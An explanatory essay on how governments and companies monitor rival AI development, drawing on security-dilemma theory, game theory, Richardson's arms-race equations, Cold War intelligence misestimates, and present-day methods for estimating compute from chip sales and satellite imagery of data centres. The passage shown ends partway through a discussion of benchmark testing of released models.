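# Monitoring rival AI development and responding without escalating an arms race

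## What does it mean to monitor a rival's AI, and how can that start an arms race?

Governments and companies that develop advanced AI watch one another closely. The most important rivals are the United States and China. Most other governments have no leading developer of their own and watch both. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete with each other and with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. These governments and companies all fear falling behind in a technology that now matters to commerce, science and war, and would like to know how far the others have got before deciding how fast to go themselves.

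Monitoring a rival's AI can feed an arms race, a build-up in which each side expands or speeds up because the other does. A government that learns its rival is ahead or nearly level has a reason to speed up, and the rival will eventually find out that it has done so. Monitoring can also have the opposite effect, because a government that can see its rival holding back has less reason to rush. During the Cold War, political scientists developed much of the theory of when each effect occurs, with missiles and navies in mind.

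### Who watches whom, and for what

In their annual assessment of foreign threats, published in March 2026, the US intelligence agencies identified China as "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). China also watches the United States. Magnier's *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (2026) reports that witnesses at a US House committee hearing in June 2026 said Chinese spies, who had long targeted American technology, were now targeting AI.

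Present capability is the easiest thing to quantify. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Such a figure depends on which tests are included, and it can easily miss models that developers use internally but have not released. Watchers also care about pace, because a rival six months behind calls for different plans depending on whether it is catching up or falling further behind.

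Intentions are harder to determine. In 2025 the American agencies judged that Beijing wanted to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, Dawn reported. Yet Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of what Beijing wants from it. An American analyst who assumes both countries are pursuing the same goal could mistake a Chinese company's work on something else for a rush toward that goal, or for a failure to keep up.

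Those monitoring a rival also want to know whether it tests its models for dangerous behaviour before using them, and how well it protects them from theft. A rival that skips the tests may move faster, and its accidents may affect other countries.

### Monitoring, disclosure and verification

Monitoring means collecting information about a rival's AI by any means, with or without its consent. For example, on 8 December 2026, *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA was passing some top-secret intelligence to American AI companies. According to *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026), a new CIA unit briefs the companies on where China is advancing or struggling, and on which American technologies Chinese intelligence agencies are targeting. Officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI, though the *Post* could not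 confirm which of them take part. The *Post*, as quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026), said the practice appears to break with a long-standing policy against giving foreign trade secrets to private American firms. Company executives, as well as officials, may now act on the intelligence.

Disclosure is information that a developer or state gives out about its own AI, voluntarily or because a law requires it. When Moonshot exhibited its Kimi K3 model at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it showed competitors there some of its progress, but it could choose what to leave out.

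Verification means checking, under agreed rules, whether a party is keeping a commitment. If the United States and China each promised to cap the compute (the chips and processing power) used to train any one model, letting each other's inspectors count the chips in their data centres would be verification. A satellite photograph of a data centre is monitoring when there is no agreement, but it can be used for verification if the owner has promised to limit the data centre's size.

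AI is harder to monitor than missiles were. Governments owned the missiles, which had no civilian use, and silos are visible from the air. Private firms build AI, and hospitals and banks can use the same models as armies. A thief can copy a finished model like any other file, and much of what makes one model better than another can't be seen from outside the lab.

### What a government can do about it

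A government that learns its rival is catching up may do nothing, which is sensible if its lead is comfortable or the news is unreliable. It may build defences, for instance by repairing vulnerable software and guarding its laboratories against theft, or speed up its own development. It may try to deny the rival inputs, as the United States has done with advanced chips since 2022. It may also make threats. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would have states sabotage any project that seemed about to let a rival dominate them. The two governments may also talk, as American and Chinese trade officials did in New York in September 2026 with AI among their topics, and they may agree on limits. A company has fewer options. It cannot ban exports, but it can lobby for a ban, release a model sooner, or spend longer on testing and hope that its competitors do the same.

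Monitoring a rival's AI creates pressure to respond but does not determine the response. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described Chinese advances as having left American AI policy at a crossroads by July 2026. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, expected the March threat assessment to put pressure on Washington to reconsider its research cuts and its investment in AI and chip manufacturing. This forecast describes the first step in an arms race, in which an official estimate of the rival becomes an argument for spending more.

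### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the underlying problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry about attack, so they gather power to be safe. This makes their neighbours feel less safe and prepare for the worst, and all of them keep gathering power because none ever has enough to feel secure.

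Robert Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the things a state does for its own security reduce the security of others. Within a country, people can protect themselves without threatening their neighbors, for example by putting bars on their windows. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were partly right, but they overlooked that German trade and colonies had already been vulnerable to the British fleet.

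The dispute over spying in late 2026 followed a similar pattern. In September Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the United States was spying on China more broadly and that Chinese firms in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets. China's commerce ministry replied that it had the will and the means to punish such acts under its Counter-Espionage Law, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). The exchange raised tension before a planned meeting of the two countries' leaders, according to CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026). News of the CIA's briefings to US tech firms followed. The briefings reportedly arose from concern that China had used its own intelligence services to obtain American secrets, according to The Express Tribune's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China’s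 AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026). Beijing did not take them as self-defence, and foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning warned against seeking "absolute advantage and technological monopoly", according to Global Times' *China expresses serious concern over CIA aid to US AI firms* (2026). Public statements are also diplomacy, so they are weak evidence of what either government privately believes. Still, each government can describe its own spying as protection against the other's.

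The dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence, and when defensive tools look like offensive ones. The second condition applies to AI. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's, so an outside observer who learns that the model exists learns little about how its owner intends to use it.

The security dilemma is even worse when leaders do not know they are in it. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, told the Senate that any nation which felt the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. Jervis uses the exchange to show how this reasoning becomes circular. A government that is sure its rival sees it as peaceful will take the rival's objections as proof of bad intent.

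### Two readings of one intelligence report

Suppose American analysts report that a Chinese developer has begun building a data centre much larger than any it now runs. The US government could respond with firmness or restraint, and respectable theories support each approach.

*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) compares two models of how states end up at war. In the spiral model, based loosely on the First World War, two states exaggerate each other's hostility. They rely on threats, the threats confirm their fears, and they end up fighting over differences they could have resolved. In the deterrence model, based on the Second World War, the danger is an aggressive state that underestimates its opponents' will to resist and takes their compromises for weakness. The two models lead to opposite advice. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare teaching note *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence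 Model"*, conciliation is safer in a spiral, while threats are safer against an aggressor.

The analysts' report would be the same under either model, but the best response would differ. Under the first, new chip controls would persuade Beijing that it needs the data centre even more, so Washington would do better to offer reassurance. Under the second, reassurance would teach Beijing that building large data centres brings concessions.

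More detail about the building would not settle the dispute over the two models, because Jervis sees it as a dispute about what the rival wants. The MIT OpenCourseWare note suggests asking whether the other state is an aggressor and whether it thinks of itself as one. A state that sincerely believes it is defending itself may react badly to firmness, even if its neighbours have good reason to fear it. The note also suggests asking whether the state's demands are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether a concession would give it the means to take more later. The last question is awkward for anyone who wants to conciliate a rival by relaxing chip controls, since chips would give it those means.

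States need to guard against both overestimating and underestimating a rival's hostility. Jervis judged that they overestimate it more often. He cited the view, which Richard Perle voiced while working for Senator Henry Jackson, that a country in doubt about Soviet intentions should build up its arms because the worst possible result was wasted money. The spiral model describes a worse result, in which each side's buildup prompts the other to arm. This can happen even when leaders are not foolish. Charles Glaser's 1997 paper *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treated the security dilemma as the model's rational foundation, since states that want only security can still drive each other into competition.

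A run of tit-for-tat moves does not, however, prove that either side has misunderstood the other. Tension between the United States and Japan rose through the 1930s because the two countries wanted incompatible things in China, and each hostile step mostly made that clear. The events of 2026 could reflect either a misunderstanding or a real conflict of aims. Jervis concluded that a policy should not fail disastrously if its makers have misjudged the rival, which means combining firmness with credible reassurance. He added that neither politicians nor academics had fully worked out how to do this.

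### When better information can change the outcome

Game theory makes it clearer what monitoring can and cannot do. In a simple game, two players, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, between restraint and racing. They could be two governments, or two laboratories deciding whether to spend another two months testing a model before release. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first in each cell and B's second.

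The first table is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would most like to race while the other holds back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B restrains itself (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 if they had restrained themselves. Even a perfect spy in B's headquarters would not help, because A's best reply is to race whatever the spy reports. If the spy reports that B is holding back, A learns only that racing will yield 4 instead of 2.

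The second table is a coordination game. Jervis discusses it under its older name, the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. The only change from the first table is that the two best outcomes have swapped places, so each player prefers shared restraint to a solo lead.

| Coordination game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
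| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on B's. If B restrains, A should too (4 against 3), and if B races, A should race (2 against 1). A therefore has to act on what it believes B will do. If the rankings are treated as amounts and *p* is the probability that B restrains, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. If A initially puts the chance that B will restrain at 40 percent, A races. Good intelligence that raises the estimate to 70 percent makes A stop, but B has to become equally confident about A, or the restraint will be one-sided. Intelligence that lowers A's estimate from 70 percent to 40 percent has the opposite effect and makes A race.

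A needs to be more confident in B when being wrong would do more harm. If restraint against a racing rival means ruin, so that the payoff in that cell is −5 instead of 1, A needs to be more than 87.5 percent sure that B will show restraint before restraint makes sense. Jervis thought this fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and he used the hydrogen bomb to illustrate it. Opponents of a crash American programme believed that the country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters believed that a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. People who expect the first developer of some future AI to gain a permanent advantage are in the same position as the supporters, and they will rarely be sure enough to wait if they have only ordinary intelligence about their rival.

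Cooperation is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma if the players expect to meet repeatedly with no known end, because each can respond to cheating in a later round. For this reason, Jervis recommends breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct at every step and loses little if the other cheats. The game would also change if both sides came to see a mutual race as the worst outcome, worse even than losing. It would then become chicken, in which a player who is certain that the other will race has to give way, so each has a motive to look as though nothing could stop it from racing.

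It is hard to tell from their conduct which game the United States and China are playing. BNN Bloomberg's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries racing to build more powerful models while voicing concerns about the risks. Two governments in the first table would do this however much they knew about each other, and two in the second would do it if neither expected the other to stop. The two governments may also fit different tables. If one prefers mutual restraint while the other prefers to win, the first is right to be suspicious.

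## What happened when states misjudged a rival's weapons?

A wrong estimate of a rival's weapons can change how much a government arms. In the 1930s, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote equations for how rivals arm in response to each other. Historians can now compare his idea with several cases, because they know what one government believed and, in most of them, what the other had built.

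### Richardson's equations

Richardson supposed that a state arms faster when its rival has more arms, and more slowly when its own arms already cost it a lot. If *x* and *y* are the arms of two similar states, then:

*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

Here *k* is the strength of each state's reaction to the other, *a* is the restraining effect of cost, and *g* is a fixed grievance, which would make a state arm even against an unarmed neighbour. Arms stop growing when the terms sum to zero. Two identical states then have equal arms, *x*, so *kx* − *ax* + *g* = 0, which gives *x* = *g*/(*a* − *k*).

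Suppose that *a* = 1, *g* = 1 and *k* = 0.5. Each state's arms then settle at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If each state overestimates the other's arms by 50 percent, it reacts as if *k* were 0.75, and its arms settle twice as high, at 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. If each overestimates by 100 percent, *k* is effectively 1, which cancels *a*, and the build-up never stops.

Underestimates have a smaller effect. If both states underestimate by half, *k* acts as 0.25 and the level falls only from 2 to about 1.3. One side's mistake also affects the other. If the first state overestimates by half and the second estimates correctly, the first settles at 2.8 and the second at 2.4, because the second reacts to the real weapons the first built in error.

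Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. In these equations, states never bluff or attack, and underestimating a rival does them no harm.

### The German bomb and the Soviet one

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Physicists who had fled Hitler knew how able their former colleagues were, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb might be possible. The letter mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. There was little other evidence, but the fear of a German bomb was reasonable. By 1945 the resulting Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people.

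In 1942 the German army decided that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and research continued on a small scale. In November 1944, Allied investigators captured a physicist's papers in Strasbourg and learned how little the Germans had done. In Richardson's terms, the United States had been reacting to a *y* close to zero. The discovery barely affected the American project, which by then no longer depended on a German threat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because that threat had gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

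The project's secrecy was also a clue to its existence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing papers on fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

American officials then underestimated the Soviet Union. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. The Americans had misjudged how much uranium the Soviets could find and how much Klaus Fuchs and other spies had told them about the American design. An American weather plane picked up radioactive debris from the test on 3 September, yet a CIA memorandum of 20 September still gave 1953 as the most likely date.

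In Richardson's model, such an underestimate is a saving, since it kept American spending down for a few years. But in January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, and in April the government paper NSC-68 recommended a huge military build-up. After North Korea invaded the South in June, American defence spending roughly tripled. The Korean War did more than the Soviet test to increase the budget, but the test had made many officials ready to believe the worst.

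### The bomber gap

In July 1955 American air attachés at Moscow's Aviation Day counted 28 Bisons, a new Soviet heavy bomber. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* concludes that the Soviets probably had only ten and flew them around the reviewing stand in different formations. The journalist Fred Kaplan notes that nobody ever confirmed this trick, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

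Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many Bison bombers as had flown. They estimated the factory's floor space from wartime German photographs and assumed that it ran two shifts, that its efficiency would rise and that another factory would soon open. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate forecast that the Soviets would have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. American planners had separately worked out that the Soviets would need about 500 to attack the United States. Kaplan argues that this match mattered more than the evidence, because analysts believed whatever fitted their view of Soviet aims.

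Economists at the CIA found the mistake by studying the numbers on the bombers' tails. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This meant the factory was making Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. In the summer of 1956, photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, also disproved an Air Force claim that the Soviets already had almost 100 Bisons, according to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* records that the official forecast for 1959 fell from 250–450 heavy bombers in the 1957 estimate to 100–150 a year later. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in all.

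By then the United States had already reacted. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), calls for more American bombers dated back to 1948 but grew much stronger after the 1955 air show, and in 1956 Congress gave the Air Force nearly a billion dollars more than President Eisenhower had requested.

### The missile gap

American analysts lowered their forecasts of Soviet bombers but did not change their minds about what the Soviets wanted. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That November, the official estimate was that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts had essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number.

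Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Bird and Bird include a CIA history that compares the forecasts of early 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had.

| | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
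| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Forecast by most US agencies | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

Agencies' estimates tended to favor their own budgets. In August 1960 the Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected 200, and the CIA expected 400. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made America's Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington was preparing to run for president, which gave him a political reason to listen.

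Even disinterested analysts would have struggled to count Soviet missiles. The CIA (1961) explained that analysts could count bombers from good information about production and military units, but for missiles they had to rely far more on indirect evidence and their sense of Soviet military thinking. A 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate*, later released by the State Department, stated that there was no direct evidence of the rate of production and that nobody had positively identified an operational launch site. The Soviets had also tested fewer missiles than expected. But U-2s had photographed only part of the country, so the Air Force could always reply that the missiles were somewhere else, and to refute this the CIA had to show that there were none in the areas it hadn't photographed.

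Gathering the proof was also risky. Eisenhower stopped the U-2 flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and partly because he hoped for an arms control agreement. After the flights resumed, the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers on 1 May 1960 as he flew to photograph suspected missile sites, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later.

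Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite programme, provided the answer. Its first successful mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The June 1961 estimate still put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100. In September a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, cut this to between 10 and 25. It forecast 75 to 125 by mid-1963, which proved correct. The Air Force dissented again and put the current number at about 50.

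The Soviet Union still looked dangerous in light of the satellite evidence. The September estimate also put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of Europe, and its drafters were more confident in that number than before.

The correction did not end the build-up either. After Sputnik the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union, and by 1967 it had 1,054 ICBMs. In 1962 Khrushchev, whose bluff no longer worked, put medium-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. The Soviets then built ICBMs quickly, and American officials underestimated them. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that the Soviets had given up trying to match American numbers, but they passed the American total around the end of the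 decade. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had warned of American vulnerability in the 1950s, showed in 1974 that official forecasts had been too low for most of the 1960s, and used this to attack the idea that exaggerated fear drove the arms race.

### A renunciation that Moscow may not have believed

On 25 November 1969 the United States announced it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. It destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, published by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. In 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. At the same time, Moscow was starting a massive expansion of its own programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The main Soviet agency came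 to run more than forty sites, its former deputy chief Ken Alibek writes in *Biohazard*.

Richardson's equations predict that Soviet work would slow once the American programme ended. One possible reason it did not is that Soviet leaders thought the American programme was continuing. American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false stories of a secret programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history of the Soviet effort, believe that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon at least partly because of such stories, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

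Disbelief was probably not the only cause. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, also points to how the Soviet military acquired weapons and to the ambitions of Soviet biologists. Their field had fallen behind the West's, and they promised the army new weapons to get genetic engineering funded. The official records are still secret, so nobody can say how much each cause mattered.

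Honest American statements might not have persuaded Moscow either. Laboratories that make vaccines can look much like laboratories that make weapons, and the 1972 treaty did not provide for inspections. Western governments, by contrast, underestimated the Soviet programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat. Washington suspected the truth, but the West grasped the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

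### Iraq before and after 1991

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. One of its methods used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had relied on in the Manhattan Project but later abandoned for bomb-making. Western analysts were not looking for such old technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the sites Iraq had declared and reported no violations.

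When the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear targets on their list. UN inspectors later found more than twenty nuclear sites, according to the US Air Force's official survey of the campaign. Many pre-war estimates had put Iraq five to ten years from a bomb. After the war, some inspectors thought it had been one to three years away, though others doubted that Iraq could have solved its engineering problems so soon.

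The discovery led to better monitoring through a 1997 IAEA protocol that gave inspectors more access to undeclared sites in the countries that accepted it. But the discovery also made American analysts readier to assume that Iraq was hiding something. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and they treated gaps in its records as signs of concealment. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no such programme. Jervis, who later studied the failure, thought the analysts' inference was plausible given Iraq's past conduct but they were far too confident in it.

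### What satellites could and could not count

*Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) argues that American and Soviet satellites ended the early Cold War's shortage of information and steadied the competition. In *Spying from Space* (2021), Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke compared which countries had reconnaissance satellites between 1950 and 2010 with data on militarised disputes between states. Countries with satellites were less likely to be attacked in a major dispute. Writing for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke said the result held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries, but they did not give the size of the effect.

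They argue that an attacker that knows it is being watched cannot count on surprise, while a state with satellites has less reason to strike first out of fear. Unlike a human spy, a satellite remains useful when everyone knows about it. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the early owners of such satellites were mostly powerful states with nuclear weapons, which also give attackers reason to hesitate.

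Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed how this kind of deterrence can fail. As Russian troops gathered in full view, Early and Gartzke suggested in Good Authority that Vladimir Putin might hesitate because of the size of the invasion he would need without surprise. They also noted that satellites could not show why the troops were there. In a 360info article after the invasion, they compared satellites to security cameras, which some criminals ignore.

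Their study measures attacks, so it cannot show whether satellites slow arms races. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union are better evidence. The two governments had already agreed on a hotline, and satellites let them also agree on limits to the number of weapons. In 1972 they froze the number of their launchers for long-range missiles. Each would check the other by national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites, sensors and intercepts. Both promised not to interfere with these or to hide launchers from them. This let the Soviet Union accept the freeze without admitting foreign inspectors, which it had always refused to do.

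The negotiators limited launchers largely because satellites could count them. A missile silo takes many months to dig and is easy to photograph, but a photograph of its lid does not show how many warheads the missile carries. In 1970 the United States had begun deploying missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. The number of American strategic warheads more than doubled over the decade, while the number of launchers barely changed.

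SALT II, which the US and Soviet leaders signed in 1979 but the US Senate never ratified, set a rule for counting the warheads on each missile. If either side had tested a type of missile with ten warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying ten. Monitors could often learn the number from test flights, so the treaty also banned encrypting test signals when doing so would impede verification. Inspectors began counting warheads on the missiles themselves only in the 1990s, under the START treaty.

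### What carries over to AI

A limit on AI data centres could fail as the limit on launchers did. Satellites can photograph data centres, but better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same chips, much as extra warheads let each superpower get more out of the same silos. AI analysts also have to prove negatives, such as that a rival has no powerful internal model (one its developer uses but has not released), and an agency that has found no sign of such a model may have missed it. Officials who want larger budgets and companies that want government support have the same reasons to believe in a hidden lead as the Air Force and Lanphier did.

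AI is easier to assess than missiles in one way, because anyone can test a model that a rival has released, whereas Americans could not test a Soviet ICBM. But assessments of AI go out of date faster. Missile sites took around 18 months or more to build, which helped the analysts of September 1961 forecast almost two years ahead. AI developers can release several models in that time, and they can copy a trained model in minutes.

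The greatest difference may be commercial demand, which would keep AI companies expanding even without a foreign rival. In Richardson's equations, this demand is part of *g*. Suppose it raises *g* from 1 to 3, with *a* and *k* as before. Two rivals who overestimate each other by half now settle at 12. With perfect intelligence they would settle at 6, which is still higher than the 4 they reached when they overestimated each other but had no commercial demand.

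## How much can outsiders learn about a rival's AI?

Outsiders can locate many of a rival's largest data centres, estimate their computing power, and test the models its companies release. They learn much less about new research methods and unreleased models. Much of the public evidence comes from research groups that buy commercial satellite photographs and from government offices that test foreign models. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but they publish little of it.

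### Chip sales and smuggling

Outsiders can estimate a country's compute by adding up the chips its companies have bought. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has disclosed that its top four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue from 2024 to 2026. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the growth of AI, uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among companies such as Microsoft and Meta, and checks the result against what each company spent on equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing AI agreements, Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. It could assign another 1.1 million only to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller firms or to owners it could not identify.

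China's AI is hard to assess because American export controls have pushed part of the chip trade underground. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, a unit analysts use to compare chips of different makes.

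Epoch reached the 660,000 figure by blending two sets of simulations. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, then raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold, which gave about 700,000.

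The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the high end, smuggling would have supplied most of China's AI compute. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, so even an exact count of smuggled chips would miss some of the compute Chinese developers use.

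### From cooling fans to a training run

Sales figures do not show where the chips went. To find them, Epoch AI starts with news reports, company announcements and building permits, then searches satellite images for large cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A building with all three is probably a data centre rather than a warehouse.

The cooling equipment also gives away the power, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its number of fans. At a Google building in Omaha it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched a permit document. The power available to the computers is then:

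*IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies this method to a site in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch judged that the first building was running in June 2025, because coloured smears in a photograph showed that fans on its cooling towers were turning. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 MW of IT power.

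To get from megawatts to compute, an analyst has to know which chips are inside. Epoch thinks that Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and puts the site's top speed at 1.60 × 10²⁰ operations per second. One H100 can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵, so:

*(1.60 × 10²⁰) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 81,000 H100-equivalents*

Now suppose that Huawei used the whole site to train one model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 30 percent of their top speed. The run would use:

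*(1.60 × 10²⁰) × 0.30 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations*

Some outsiders guess that training the largest American models of early 2026 took about 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would occupy Horinger for eight months.

Each step adds some error. Epoch's analysis suggests that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time, so Horinger's 170 MW could easily be 120 or 240. If the chips ran at anywhere from 20 to 40 percent of their top speed, the 90-day run could total between 1.8 × 10²⁶ and 7 × 10²⁶ operations. These figures also assume that Huawei trains in 8-bit arithmetic. Training in 16-bit arithmetic would halve the total, because chips usually work half as fast in it.

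Mistaking the type of chip matters even more. Google's chips do more work per watt than Huawei's, and Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts 199,000 H100-equivalents in a site with 237 MW of IT power. An analyst who applied that ratio to Horinger would estimate 143,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

Satellite photographs can mislead in other ways. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic amount for a building of its size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling unit for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Photographs also don't show who is renting the chips, or whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 percent, and most of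 the sites were in the United States.

Photographs also come at intervals. Epoch's dated observations of Horinger's southern zone show one building almost finished on 12 May 2026 and running on 18 August, by which time the site's compute had doubled. Someone relying on those observations could have learned of the change up to 14 weeks late. This is an example of detection lag, the time between a rival changing course and the other side learning of it. The lag is short compared with the 20 months between clearing the land and opening the first building, so large construction projects give plenty of warning.

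### Testing the models a rival releases

Three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with enough chips can then run the models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests such models on its own servers.

In April 2026 it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine benchmarks, or sets of test problems, in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from the design of exams. The method assigns an ability θ to each model and a difficulty δ to each problem, and assumes that the probability of a correct answer is:

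*p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

CAISI used the test results to estimate each model's ability and each problem's difficulty on the same scale. A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability, and every 400 extra points of ability multiply its odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given problem were about 14 times as high.

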